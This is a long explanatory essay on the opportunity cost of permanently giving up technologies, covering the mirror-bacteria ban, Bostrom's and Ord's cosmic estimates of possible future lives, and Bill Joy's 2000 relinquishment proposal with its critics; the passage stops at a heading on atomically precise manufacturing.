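# The opportunity cost of giving up a technology forever, at cosmic scale

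## What it means to give up a technology for good, and how the cost is counted

Relinquishment is a decision never to develop or use a technology. Writers on the long-term future have proposed it for several technologies that might destroy a civilization, including machines that copy themselves, factories that build objects atom by atom, and artificial intelligence far more capable than any human. Most of these exist only as designs or research goals.

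People who promise to give up a technology forever do so to avoid its dangers, but they also give up its possible benefits for every later generation. The technology might have cured diseases, made energy cheap or carried people to other stars. The size of this loss, the opportunity cost, depends on what else those generations could build and on how much of the future one counts. The calculation assumes that people keep the promise, since the full loss occurs only if they do, and it doesn't address whether a government could enforce a ban.

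### Never, not yet, and not unless

A civilization that delays a technology by a hundred years loses a century of its benefits, while one that relinquishes it loses all of them. The Earth should stay habitable for about another billion years, so a century's delay loses one ten-millionth of that time. The difference between delay and relinquishment is even greater if the civilization could settle space. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) counts even several million years as a "brief" delay, because a civilization that cannot expand faster than light would need billions of years to reach 1 percent of the resources open to it. An argument for delaying a technology is therefore far from enough to justify giving it up forever.

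A conditional ban forbids a technology until a condition is met, such as somebody showing that the technology is safe or finding a defense against it. Such a ban may last forever, but the people who impose it allow for lifting it. Its opportunity cost is about the same as that of a delay if the condition is almost sure to be met, and nearly as high as that of relinquishment if there is almost no hope of meeting it.

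The open door also has a value of its own. Bostrom argues that people today may be badly confused about which outcomes are worth wanting, and that there is great "option value" in preserving humanity's ability to learn better and steer accordingly. A promise for all time binds people who will probably know far more than those who made it. (Then again, an option to build a dangerous thing is also an option to build it by mistake.)

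A civilization can also miss out on a technology's benefits because nobody thinks of it, or because the civilization collapses first. Nobody chose that loss, so it is not an opportunity cost. If the laws of physics make a technology impossible, a civilization loses nothing by renouncing it, although it cannot know that. The less likely a speculative technology is to work, the less one should expect to lose by renouncing it.

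### Counting the cost

The opportunity cost of a choice is the value of the best future it closes off, minus the value of the future it leaves open. For a technology, that means a comparison between two whole futures:

opportunity cost = (value of the best future with the technology) − (value of the best future without it)

Each term covers everything that happens in that future, including the other inventions people make. In the first term, "best" means that the technology works and destroys nothing; the danger is counted separately, as a probability. It also means that the opportunity cost can never be negative, because a civilization that has the technology could always choose not to use it and live the best future without it. In the second term, "best" means that people respond sensibly to the ban by putting their money and talent into the next best alternative.

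That next best thing is a substitute, another technology that can do all or part of what the relinquished one would have done. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the best future with some technology is worth 100, and that the technology's work accounts for 40 of that. If other machines could supply 35 of those 40, the best future without the technology is worth 95. Giving it up therefore costs 5, rather than the 40 we would get by counting everything it can do.

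Substitutes can arrive late or work badly, and over a very long future it is much worse for them to work badly. A substitute that takes an extra thousand years to develop sets the civilization back by a thousand years only once, while one that wastes a tenth of the energy it handles keeps wasting it for as long as the civilization lasts. Bostrom makes the general point that losses from a persistent inefficiency become very large when the future is astronomically long.

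The opportunity cost of giving up several technologies can't be found by assessing each one separately and adding the results. If two technologies can each do the same job, worth 40, then giving up only one loses nothing, because the other can still do the job. Giving up both loses 40. A substitute is also unavailable in the future without a technology if it depends on that technology, or if it is dangerous enough that people would give it up for the same reasons.

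### Mirror bacteria, a cheap case

Biologists have recently worked through a decision of this kind on a much smaller scale. Many of the molecules of life, such as DNA and proteins, can exist in two forms that mirror each other like left and right hands, and living things use almost only one of the two. Chemists can already make many of the opposite, "mirror-image" molecules, but nobody has made a mirror bacterium, which would be a whole living cell made of them.

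In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, published in *Science* in December 2024, 38 scientists judged that mirror bacteria could do unprecedented and irreversible harm (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024). "Unless compelling evidence emerges that mirror life would not pose extraordinary dangers", they wrote, nobody should create such organisms, even with safeguards built in, and funders should make clear that they will not support the work. Some of the signatories had held the creation of mirror bacteria as a long-term goal, so they were giving up a project of their own. Strictly, they proposed a conditional ban, since the right evidence would lift it.

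Giving up mirror bacteria would mean forgoing only a few benefits, mainly in manufacturing. Mirror-image molecules are promising as drugs because they resist breakdown in the body and can avoid detection by the immune system. Mirror bacteria might produce them in bulk, much as drug makers already use ordinary bacteria. The World Health Organization's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) adds a more speculative use, using the living cells themselves to deliver therapies. The remaining motive is curiosity. "The other motivation is just that it's a challenge," Jack Szostak, a chemist who signed the *Science* article, says in Harvard Magazine's *The Dangers of Mirror Life* (2025).

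Chemists can build the same molecules directly, which is a good substitute for manufacturing them with mirror bacteria. Adamala and colleagues asked for no new restrictions on that work. According to Harvard Magazine, advances in chemical synthesis have already made the bacterial route unnecessary; WHO, more cautiously, expects that synthesis "could" meet therapeutic needs. For cell therapies, the *Science* group points to alternative routes, and WHO doubts that mirror bacteria would be much use, because such therapies are hard to manufacture even with natural bacteria. The remaining loss is the knowledge that would come from building a mirror cell. Research on building ordinary cells from scratch, which the group wants to continue, would presumably supply some of it.

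Sebastian Oehm, another of the signatories, says in BBC Science Focus' *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (2026), "Mirror bacteria are not very useful, but very dangerous." Oehm co-founded a company that works on mirror proteins, which gives him a commercial interest in treating mirror molecules separately from mirror organisms. WHO, which has no such interest, draws the same distinction.

This accounting covers only the uses of mirror bacteria that the experts can foresee, mostly in medicine. A permanent promise not to make the bacteria would also give up uses that nobody has thought of. This extra loss is probably small, because chemistry would keep improving over the same period.

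The opportunity cost rises as the ban widens. To keep a safe distance from the final step, governments might also forbid some of the earlier research, including work that is useful for other purposes. For example, biologists disagree about the mirror version of the ribosome, the part of a cell that assembles proteins. Some think nobody should make one, while others think it would simplify the manufacture of mirror molecules. In *A Firebreak for Mirror Life*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, a physical scientist at RAND, an American research institute, accepts that a wide enough "firebreak" around mirror organisms may rule out beneficial applications, and thinks this may be a necessary trade-off. The opportunity cost then includes everything inside the firebreak, not only the bacteria.

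During 2026 the recommendation gathered official support. The UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board called in *Mirror Life* for clear "red lines" well before such organisms become feasible. UNESCO's bioethics committee has recommended a precautionary global moratorium, and two American funders, the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and Renaissance Philanthropy, have said they will not fund attempts, as the news site ECOticias reported. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) came closest to full relinquishment in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*. They want the United States to commit to not developing mirror life, even if it suspects that others are trying. BBC Science Focus reported in July that no group was known to be working on a mirror organism. In November, Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues (2026) estimated in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* that the capability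 was 10 to 30 years away.

David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, disputes the estimate of the risk from mirror life. He told BBC Science Focus that the evidence for the danger is weak and that drug-resistant germs are probably the greater threat. In *How to Safely Study "Mirror Life"* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2025), John Evans and four colleagues accept the possible dangers but also see possible benefits, and they prefer a series of decision points in the research to an outright ban. Of the two objections, only theirs disputes the opportunity cost.

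### Existential catastrophe and technological maturity

Hardly anyone's hopes for the distant future depend on mirror bacteria, but other technologies may affect everything a civilization could become. Bostrom's term for a loss of that size is an existential catastrophe, which means the extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life or the permanent and drastic loss of its potential. He distinguishes four classes of existential catastrophe by reference to technological maturity, which means capabilities that give economic productivity and control over nature close to the feasible maximum.

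In human extinction, humanity dies out before it reaches maturity. In permanent stagnation, it survives but never reaches maturity, perhaps because civilization collapses and does not recover, or because progress levels off far below the maximum. In flawed realization, humanity reaches maturity in a way that yields only a small part of the possible value and cannot be corrected. Bostrom's example is a rich civilization of machines without consciousness, in which there is arguably no one to enjoy the wealth. In subsequent ruination, humanity reaches maturity with good prospects but then loses them permanently, for instance to hostile extraterrestrials.

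Permanent stagnation is the class of existential catastrophe that poses a problem for anyone who favors relinquishment. One of Bostrom's routes to it is a stable global regime that blocks further technological change. A civilization that gave up all new invention would fit that description, and would have caused one existential catastrophe to avoid another. Giving up a single technology need not have that result. It depends on how close people could come to the feasible maximum by other means, which is the question of substitutes again on a far larger scale. The question is hard because Bostrom illustrates technological maturity with self-replicating space probes, molecular nanotechnology and superintelligent minds, which are much the same technologies that people propose to give up.

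Bostrom adds in a note that a mature civilization does not have to use all its capabilities, as long as it could develop and deploy them easily and quickly if it decided to. So a civilization that could still build some machine, but kept a promise never to build it, would not count as stagnant. If the promise could never be undone and most of the possible value went unrealized as a result, that future would count as flawed realization instead.

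Neither label implies that relinquishment would be a mistake. Bostrom defines stagnation descriptively, and he allows that an existential catastrophe can be beneficial if it prevents a worse one that would otherwise certainly have occurred. A defender of relinquishment could claim that it does this, since a limited future is better than none. But a dangerous technology might or might not cause disaster, while a promise never to use it gives up its benefits for certain, so comparing the two requires expected value.

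The expected value of a choice is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A one-in-ten chance of something worth 1,000, and nothing otherwise, has an expected value of 100.

Technologies that do not yet exist have no accident statistics, so the probabilities have to be degrees of belief, meaning the confidence a reasonable observer should have given the evidence available now. Bostrom illustrates this with a cave that may contain a hungry lion. Even if the cave is in fact empty, a person who cannot tell is right to stay out if the expected harm of entering outweighs the expected benefit. The break-even risk is the probability of catastrophe at which developing a technology and relinquishing it have equal expected value, and it rises with the opportunity cost. For mirror bacteria it is close to zero, because chemists can get almost all of the benefits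 in other ways.

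## Bostrom's estimates of the lives at stake

Giving up mirror bacteria would be a small loss because they could only ever have a few uses. Giving up interstellar travel would be a much larger one, since people could then never use anything beyond the Solar System. Bostrom has tried to estimate how many lives depend on such technologies.

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) starts from the fact that nearly all starlight now shines into empty space. A more advanced civilization could use that energy to support people. Bostrom uses "astronomical waste" to mean the value lost while the resources of the reachable universe go unused, and he estimates how fast that loss grows.

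### From stars to lives

The calculation covers the Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxies that includes the Milky Way. It contains roughly 10¹³ stars (a 1 followed by 13 zeros, or ten trillion). Bostrom supposes that a future civilization builds computers around each star, powers them with its light, and uses them to run emulated minds, which are simulations of human brains detailed enough to have experiences like ours. The arithmetic has two steps:

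10¹³ stars × 10⁴² operations per second per star = 10⁵⁵ operations per second

10⁵⁵ operations per second ÷ 10¹⁷ operations per second per brain = 10³⁸ minds at once

If each mind lives for a century, about 10³⁸ lives are lost for every century that the supercluster stays unsettled, or about 10²⁹ per second.

The figure of 10⁴² comes from the futurist Robert Bradbury. It assumes computers made by atomically precise manufacturing (APM), also called molecular nanotechnology, in which objects are built by guiding molecules into chosen positions. Bostrom takes 10¹⁷ as a typical estimate of the brain's computing power, adds that the true number may be lower, and thinks that simulating the minds' surroundings would take little extra computing. He also mentions a far higher estimate, 10⁴⁶ lives per century, but rejects its assumption that a civilization could use all the wasted energy.

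Bostrom gives a second figure for readers who doubt that a computer could host a mind. It assumes that 10¹⁰ biological people could live around an average star. The supercluster could then hold 10²³ people at a time, and each second of delay would lose more than 10¹³ lives.

Bostrom says that the exact numbers don't matter, only that they are huge, which is true for the essay's question about delay. But the cost of giving up one particular technology is the difference between two futures, so the gaps between his estimates matter a great deal. His estimate for emulated people is 10¹⁵ times his estimate for biological people.

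### What each technology adds

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom gives totals for the whole future instead of rates of loss. The smallest is 10¹⁶ lives, based on a billion people living on Earth for a billion years. It assumes no new technology except what people need to live sustainably on one planet for that long.

The next total is 10³⁴ years of biological human life, or 10³² lives of a hundred years each. It assumes that people can travel to every galaxy still within reach, that one star in a thousand has a planet that can support a billion people for a billion years, and that nobody builds any other place to live.

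The largest total is 10⁵⁴ years of life for emulated minds, or 10⁵² lives. This assumes the same travel, plus emulation, plus Bradbury's computers running around each star for 5 billion years. (The paper equates this total with 10⁷¹ computer operations, which seems to leave out the number of seconds in a year. Bostrom's own inputs give about 10⁷⁸.)

None of the three totals depends on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best human abilities in nearly every field. Superintelligence would be a fast way to get the other technologies. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) expect it to bring space settlement within a number of years. They estimate an even higher potential of about 10³⁵ biological lives or 10⁵⁸ digital ones, and assume that no other civilization has claimed the stars first.

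These biological totals leave most of each star's energy unused. Newberry (2021), in *How many lives does the future hold?*, notes that the Sun gives out about two billion times the power that sustains life on Earth, and estimates that its output could support 2 × 10¹⁹ biological humans. They would have to live mostly in artificial habitats in space, because there are far too few planets.

The table puts these estimates together, rounded to the nearest power of ten.

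| What is missing | The best that people could still do | Possible lives |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Run emulated minds around every reachable star | 10⁵² |
| Emulated minds | Live in artificial habitats around every reachable star | 10⁴⁶ |
| Travel between galaxies | Run emulated minds around every star in the Milky Way | 10⁴⁴ |
| Travel between stars | Run emulated minds around the Sun | 10³³ |
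| Emulated minds and artificial habitats | Live on naturally habitable planets in every reachable galaxy | 10³² |
| Emulated minds and travel between stars | Live in artificial habitats around the Sun | 10²⁷ |
| All space settlement | Run emulated minds on Earth | 10²¹ |
| All space settlement and emulated minds | Live on Earth as biological people | 10¹⁶ |

The totals of 10⁵², 10³² and 10¹⁶ are Bostrom's, and 10²⁷ is Newberry's. The entries for 10⁴⁶, 10⁴⁴ and 10³³ come from multiplying the two authors' figures for a single star by the number of stars within reach, which is about 10¹⁹ on Bostrom's assumptions and 10¹¹ for the Milky Way alone. The figure of 10²¹ takes Newberry's estimate that 1 percent of the sunlight reaching the ground could support 140 trillion digital people, and extends it over a billion years. (Newberry's own total is only 10¹⁸, because it allows for just a million years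 on Earth.)

How much is lost by giving up emulated minds depends on what else people can build. They keep one part in 10²⁰ of the possible lives if they can live only on natural planets, but one part in a million if they can build habitats. Habitats are therefore an enormously valuable substitute, though by a plain count of lives, nearly all the possible lives are still lost.

How efficiently a civilization uses resources can also matter more than how many it reaches. A civilization that never left the Solar System but ran emulated minds on the Sun's full output would have ten times as many lives as one that settled biological people on the natural planets of every reachable galaxy.

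APM has no row of its own because it affects the totals only through the efficiency of the computers. The Sun's output is about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, and Bradbury's figure allows 10²⁵ minds per star, so each mind gets about 40 watts, roughly twice what a human brain uses. The estimate of 10⁵² lives therefore requires computers about half as efficient as a brain, whether or not they are made with APM. If the best computers made without APM used a thousand times as much power, the total would fall to 10⁴⁹.

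Self-replicating machines have no row either. The totals assume that people reach the stars, and how they would do so is a separate question.

Emulated minds might not have experiences, but Bostrom points out that even a 1 percent chance that the largest estimate is right leaves an enormous expected value. One percent of 10⁵² is 10⁵⁰, still ten thousand times the figure for biological people in habitats. This reasoning adds up future lives and counts each equally, an approach many philosophers reject.

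### Why a permanent loss is different from a delay

Bostrom concludes that safety matters far more than speed, because reducing existential risk by a single percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years. He holds this view even though work that got the supercluster settled one second earlier would add 10²⁹ lives, a benefit hardly any charity could match.

The reason is that a delay loses only a small share of a very long future:

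share lost through delay = length of the delay ÷ length of the future

A delay of 10 million years loses 1 percent of a billion-year future. Raising the chance of having that future by one percentage point gains 1 percent of its value, so the two balance. Galaxies last for several billion years, which is why the estimate is "over" 10 million years. The calculation assumes that every year after people settle has the same value to them.

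A given delay loses a smaller share of a longer future, but the share lost by giving up a technology forever doesn't shrink. Settling the Virgo Supercluster a century late would lose 10³⁸ of the roughly 5 × 10⁴⁵ lives it could hold over 5 billion years, or one in 50 million, while never settling it would lose all of them. If a technology would have supplied a tenth of the value in every century, giving it up loses a tenth of the total, whether the future lasts a thousand years or a trillion.

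This holds even if the future is likely to be much shorter than Bostrom supposes. Thorstad (2023) argues in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that such calculations often ignore background risk, the danger from everything other than the risk under discussion. If civilization could expect only 10 million more years, one percentage point of risk would be worth a delay of 100,000 years, but the technology that supplied a tenth of the future's value would still supply a tenth of it.

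Bostrom sums up the utilitarian case for putting safety before speed in the maxim "Minimize existential risk!" The later paper offers a rule of thumb called maxipok, which is to maximize the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. The rule works well for delays, which hardly affect the total, but it can go wrong for relinquishment because it treats all OK outcomes alike.

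Suppose, with invented numbers, that the best future is worth 100 and that developing some technology brings a 5 percent chance of extinction. Giving it up removes that risk but permanently lowers the future's value to 90. Maxipok favors giving it up, because a future worth 90 is not a catastrophe, so an OK outcome is certain. But developing the technology has a higher expected value, 95. Maxipok fails in this case, though Bostrom says it is "at best" a rule of thumb.

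### The shrinking reachable universe

A civilization that sets out later has fewer galaxies to settle, a loss that the simple formula leaves out. The universe's expansion is speeding up, so distant galaxies are steadily moving out of reach of anything sent from Earth, even light.

The philosopher Toby Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates that the region people could still affect, starting now and moving at the speed of light, has a radius of 16.5 billion light years and contains about 20 billion galaxies. According to the *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025), which gives the same boundary, most of the galaxies in pictures such as the Hubble Deep Field already lie beyond it.

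About three galaxies become unreachable each year, which is only one part in 5 billion of the total. A delay of a million years loses about 0.02 percent of the galaxies, and a delay of 50 million years loses 1 percent. The losses become serious after about a billion years, when a fifth of the galaxies are out of reach. After roughly 150 billion years, a civilization could reach only the few dozen galaxies that gravity binds to our own.

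On these figures, reducing existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of about 50 million years, which is consistent with Bostrom's figure of "over 10 million". Ord points out that waiting a year would be worthwhile if it improved the speed of the spacecraft, the chance of surviving until launch, or the quality of what people did in each galaxy by one part in 5 billion. He had already rejected "a grand strategy of haste" for the same reason in *The precipice* (Ord, 2020).

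A permanent limit on speed would leave a civilization with much less matter than a late start would. The volume a civilization can reach grows with the cube of its speed, so one that could never exceed 10 percent of the speed of light would lose 99.9 percent of what was physically reachable. One that waited 10 billion years and then left at close to the speed of light would lose about 80 percent.

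Ord's calculation assumes that dark energy, the unknown cause of the accelerating expansion, keeps a constant density. The measurements Ord cites agree with this to within about 10 percent, but they do not rule out the alternatives. If the acceleration stopped, the number of reachable galaxies might be unlimited, and even less would be lost by waiting. If dark energy grew stronger, it could eventually tear galaxies and even atoms apart, which would leave much less time for delay.

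### Is every technology necessary?

Bostrom uses the size of the possible future to argue that permanent stagnation is an existential catastrophe. Mature technology would let a civilization reach far more matter and energy and get more value out of each unit. If most of the possible value depends on these two gains, a civilization that never develops such technology loses most of that value. It may also die with the Earth, since if it never left the planet it would have to cope with a brightening Sun in about a billion years.

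By the table's rough estimates, settling the natural planets of every reachable galaxy, rather than Earth alone, would multiply the number of lives by 10¹⁶. Replacing those biological populations with emulated minds powered by all the starlight would multiply it by another 10²⁰.

The maximum may be far higher still. According to Ord, stars will radiate less than 0.1 percent of their mass as light, while matter falling into a black hole can release 5.7 percent of its mass as energy. A civilization that learned to use this energy could have over fifty times as much as one that only collected starlight. Anyone who values future lives as Bostrom does therefore has a strong reason to avoid giving up technological progress as a whole.

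But a civilization may come close to the maximum without having every technology. The argument is about large jobs, such as crossing interstellar space or running minds efficiently, while people usually propose giving up one particular tool. If the next best tool does the job 97 percent as well forever, the civilization loses 3 percent of the value of that job. That loss could still amount to an astronomical number of lives and be a good reason to keep the tool, even though the civilization has not stagnated.

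One of Bostrom's own ideas seems to support this. *Superintelligence 8*, a summary of a chapter of his book *Superintelligence*, describes a "wise singleton", a civilization that is patient, careful about existential risks, internally united and free of opponents. Bostrom appears to conclude that such a civilization would need surprisingly little to take over much of the accessible universe. Human intelligence would be enough, and so would some sets of skills that were strong in only a few narrow areas.

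The threshold gives less support than it seems to for the claim that people can do without the technology forever, partly because humanity is neither united nor especially patient. The threshold also concerns only the abilities a civilization starts with. A wise civilization with modest abilities could succeed by inventing whatever it lacked, including the technology that somebody now proposes to give up. To show that people can do without that technology forever, one has to find another way of doing its work.

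## Bill Joy's proposal to give up genetics, nanotechnology and robotics

Bill Joy, a co-founder and the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, made probably the most famous call for relinquishment in April 2000, before Bostrom published any of these estimates. In his Wired article *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy wanted people to give up dangerous work in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, in which he included building machines as intelligent as humans. Several writers replied that people would lose far too much by doing so.

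Joy defined relinquishment as limiting "development of the technologies that are too dangerous" by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. He set no condition for lifting the limits and no date for reviewing them, and wrote that some knowledge is "best forgone". (His later formula, the title of Danaylov's *Bill Joy At TED* (2010), was softer: we can't pick the future, but we can steer it.)

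### Why self-replication worried him

The products of all three fields might copy themselves. "A bomb is blown up only once," Joy wrote, but one robot can become many. Computer viruses already copied themselves, but at worst they disabled a network. Joy thought a replicator loose in the physical world could do far more harm.

Joy feared a different disaster from each field. A terrorist or a careless laboratory might release an engineered plague. Nanotechnologists might build microscopic machines that spread like bacteria and reduce living things to dust, the "gray goo" problem. An intelligent robot that could build improved copies of itself would start a new species, which might displace ours. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and closely guarded information, but Joy feared that these technologies would require only knowledge, so a small group or even one person could cause a disaster.

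Joy thought the key breakthrough in nanotechnology was likely by about 2020 and intelligent robots were possible by 2030. He cited the philosopher John Leslie's estimate that the overall risk of human extinction was at least 30 percent.

### What Joy thought people would lose

Joy acknowledged that the technologies could be useful. He expected genetic engineering to raise crop yields and to treat or cure most diseases. He also cited benefits described by the nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler, including very cheap solar power, cures for cancer and the common cold, and spaceflight more accessible than crossing an ocean. Robotics offered near-immortality, if people could move their minds into machines.

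Joy argued that these benefits were worth less than they seemed. He considered it common sense "that there is a limit to our material needs", and he cited the Dalai Lama's view that material progress is not the key to happiness. He also doubted that a person who moved into a machine would still be human. But he never asked whether safer technologies could supply the same cures and cheap energy. Asking this might have helped his case, because people give up a technology more easily when they can get its benefits elsewhere than when they must learn not to want them.

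Joy's model was the American decision to abandon biological weapons. That decision is a poor guide to how much his proposal would sacrifice, because the United States gave up only weapons and concluded that it would be safer without them. Joy admitted that his three technologies do not divide clearly into commercial and military uses.

He also left it unclear how much of each field he wanted to stop. He thought rice engineered to contain vitamin A was probably a good thing, and his discussion of verification covered only "certain" technologies within the three fields. His critics mostly estimated what would be lost by stopping all three fields.

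### More and Kurzweil count the living

The philosopher Max More replied in May 2000 in the Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*. The institute promoted using technology to overcome human limits. More compared Joy's reasoning to Pascal's Wager, the argument that people should believe in God because belief requires little sacrifice and may bring an infinite reward. More agreed that relinquishment would be the right choice if it required little sacrifice and greatly reduced the risk of extinction, but he thought Joy had reached that conclusion only by leaving out most of what would be lost.

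More first counts the billions of people who suffer from illness, injury and hunger. He lists cancer, heart disease, birth defects, Parkinson's disease, depression and chronic pain, which he expected the new technologies to tackle. The largest item is aging, which he calls the "serial extinction of humanity". He says people dread a disaster that would kill everyone at once but hardly notice that everyone is already dying one at a time.

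He expects the cures "not too far in the future" but doesn't estimate how many lives or years they would save. His one concession on substitutes is that people might voluntarily give up an inherently dangerous method where a safer one exists. He doesn't consider whether ordinary medicine might eventually cure the same diseases. He also says that mere survival is not enough, and that he might reject relinquishment even if it did improve the odds of survival, because he values knowledge and progress for their own sake.

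The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose conversation and book had first alarmed Joy, replied in October with *Promise and Peril* (2000). He agreed that the dangers were real, but asked whether anyone should tell millions of people with cancer that all bioengineered treatments were canceled because somebody might misuse the technology. He pointed out that much of humanity still lived in poverty, and that few people would want to go back to the short, disease-filled lives of two centuries earlier.

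The comparison with the past is good evidence that technology brings large benefits, including many that nobody foresaw. It is weaker evidence about the risk, because most earlier inventions could not have killed everyone, and people can only look back on a history in which none did.

Kurzweil added that giving up technological progress would be "economic suicide for individuals, companies and nations". Part of that loss comes from falling behind competitors, and it would disappear if everyone stopped together. The rest is wealth that nobody would create, which is a true opportunity cost. He repeated the argument in *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*, a later exchange in MIT Technology Review, where he spoke of economic gains "in the decades ahead". His boldest forecast in *Promise and Peril* is that the 21st century will bring as much progress as 20,000 years at a constant rate. If so, even a short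 halt would sacrifice a lot of progress, but he makes no estimate for later centuries.

Of these writers, Kurzweil came closest to asking what could replace a forbidden technology. He argued that the good and bad parts of technology are hard to separate, since medicine depends on chemistry, physics and computing, so a ban on a whole field would destroy much that is harmless. He preferred "fine-grained" relinquishment, in which engineers would give up only machines that can copy themselves in a natural environment, as Drexler's Foresight Institute had proposed. Another option was to ban replicators that carry their own instructions. Machines in a design by the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle would instead have to fetch their instructions from a secure central server, and would presumably stop copying themselves if the server stopped sending them.

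If such rules worked, people could keep most of nanotechnology's benefits and give up only the replicators that Joy feared most. The rules would help less with genetics and robotics. Kurzweil conceded that Merkle's design is impossible for ordinary living organisms, because they carry their own DNA. A rule about copying also would not make an intelligent robot friendly.

Kurzweil took some comfort from computer viruses, which he said do damage worth less than a tenth of 1 percent of the benefit people get from computers. That ratio is useful when people can repair the damage and carry on, but it is little help in judging a technology that might do no harm for a century and then kill everyone.

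Both men also thought that a broad ban would fail in practice and leave the technologies to the least responsible people.

In *The Proactionary Principle*, which grew out of a 2004 conference, More later turned his argument into a general rule. He asks decision makers to estimate "the lost opportunities of abandoning a technology" and to consider the costs and risks of substitutes. The economics website Econlib (2007) credited the principle with a deep appreciation of opportunity cost, since unseen lost progress is as real a loss as visible damage. But the rule gives immediate threats priority over distant ones, which tends to shorten the period that decision makers consider.

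He has since made the same argument about AI. In an online debate in January 2026, he warned that aging will kill everyone now alive and said that artificial general intelligence could help prevent it, according to Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026). Wood (2023), in *The rise of AI beware binary thinking*, had objected to an earlier version because it seemed to offer only two choices, stopping advanced AI or hurrying to build it. A third choice would be to delay the technology long enough to make it safer.

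### Brown and Duguid doubt the forecasts

John Seely Brown, the chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a researcher at Berkeley, did not estimate the loss and doubted that anyone knew enough to do so. In *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* (2000), they accused futurists of counting "1, 2, 3 . . . a million", as if every step after the first were easy. They wrote that the promise and the threat of nanotechnology both seemed immeasurable because the technology still existed almost entirely as designs. Computer simulations had shown that molecular machines were possible in theory, but nobody had worked out how to turn them into a practical system.

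Their longer reply, *Don't Count Society Out* (2001), gives examples of how badly such forecasts can fail. In 1940 the physicist R. M. Langer predicted that families would heat their homes with uranium and drive cars with a nuclear plant the size of a typewriter. As late as 1974, experts expected the United States to have about 4,000 nuclear power plants by the end of the century, but it ended up with about 100. Brown and Duguid thought that Langer, who foresaw benefits, and Joy, who foresaw disaster, both made the mistake of projecting a technology's path without asking how governments, markets and protesters would change it.

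According to the Foresight Institute's *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy*, the computer scientist Michael Dertouzos pointed out that people still cannot agree whether cars have been good for society, and asked how Joy could judge technologies that did not exist yet. The same objection applies to More and Kurzweil, whose cures did not exist either.

Doubts about whether a technology will ever work affect the choice only if they apply more to its benefits than to its harms, or the reverse. If a technology has a one in ten chance of working, its expected benefits and expected harms both fall to a tenth, and the comparison between them stays the same. Joy thought the doubts applied more to the benefits of nanotechnology, because he believed that destructive uses would be far easier to develop than constructive ones.

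Brown and Duguid, by contrast, argued that a replicator needs a suitable environment, and that early artificial ones would be weak and would survive only in conditions that people control. That lowers the danger without reducing the benefits. They also warned that overreacting to a threat can do harm. Thomas Malthus, for example, predicted in the 18th century that population would outrun the food supply, and he helped to justify harsh laws against the poor. His projections implied that the population would grow 256-fold by 2000, but it grew about sixfold.

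Their own forecasts have a mixed record. They were right to be cautious about nanotechnology, because the machines Joy imagined are still science fiction, as Pethokoukis notes in *'Why the Future Doesn't Need Us,' a quarter century later*. But they also wrote that computer science was almost as far as ever from matching a five-year-old's ability to use language and learn. Computers now converse fluently, and Joy's date of 2030 for intelligent machines looks much more reasonable than it did then.

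### Counting later generations

None of these writers put a value on the lives of people thousands or millions of years from now. Joy mentioned von Neumann probes, spacecraft that build copies of themselves from material they find at each star. Some people had proposed them as a way to escape the dangers on Earth, but he objected that most of humanity would be left behind and that the dangers might follow the rest. He accepted that humanity would almost certainly have to leave within 5 billion years, but he did not list the chance to settle the galaxy among the things humanity might lose under his proposal.

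About six billion people were alive in 2000. Even Bostrom's lowest estimate, which assumes humanity never leaves Earth, allows for more than a million later lives for each of them. Counting those lives makes extinction far worse, which strengthens Joy's argument. It also weakens More's comparison between extinction and aging, because people who die of old age can still leave descendants.

For a cancer patient in 2000 who needed a cure within a few years, a hundred-year ban would have been as bad as a permanent one. Much of More and Kurzweil's case is therefore against any long delay, but such a delay does little harm when every generation counts equally.

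Pethokoukis quotes an estimate by Eli Dourado that getting mature nanotechnology one year sooner would be worth about a trillion dollars, even if it had only a 1 percent chance of doubling the world's output. On that estimate, giving it up forever would lose a trillion dollars every year. But economists usually give later income less weight. If they discount it by 3 percent a year, the endless series of losses is worth only about 33 trillion dollars today, and losses more than a century away make up about a twentieth of that.

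If a technology is given up, there may be no other way to cure a disease within a few decades, but over a million years people might well find one through ordinary medicine. Joy's proposal makes finding an alternative harder because he wanted to limit both genetic engineering and nanotechnology, which might substitute for each other in medicine.

Whether relinquishment is the better choice depends on how much people could achieve without the three technologies. Suppose that Leslie's entire 30 percent risk of extinction came from Joy's three fields and that giving them up would remove it. Developing them would then preserve, on average, 70 percent of the value of the best possible future. If people could reach 90 percent of that value by other means, relinquishment would be better. But if relinquishment confined people to the Earth as biological beings, there would be only 10¹⁶ lives out of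 a possible 10⁵², and counting lives alone, even a 30 percent risk would be well worth taking.

People on Earth would lose very little under Kurzweil's narrow ban on machines that copy themselves in a natural environment, since factories could do the same work. Read literally, though, the ban would also cover von Neumann probes, and a probe at even the nearest star would wait more than eight years for a reply if it had to fetch its instructions from a server on Earth. Although this rule would take the least from people alive today, it could cause one of the largest losses in the distant future unless there is another way to settle the stars.

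## Atomically precise manufacturing: what it would make possible

People on Earth would lose little from Kurzweil's narrow ban only if factories could build things atom by atom without machines that roam about copying themselves. Drexler had already designed such a factory. His first book, *Engines of Creation* (1986), imagined tiny mobile "assemblers" that could build almost anything, the idea behind Joy's fear of gray goo. *Nanosystems* (1992) replaced them with a desktop-sized system closer to an ordinary factory, with machinery that stays in one place.

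### From molecules to finished products

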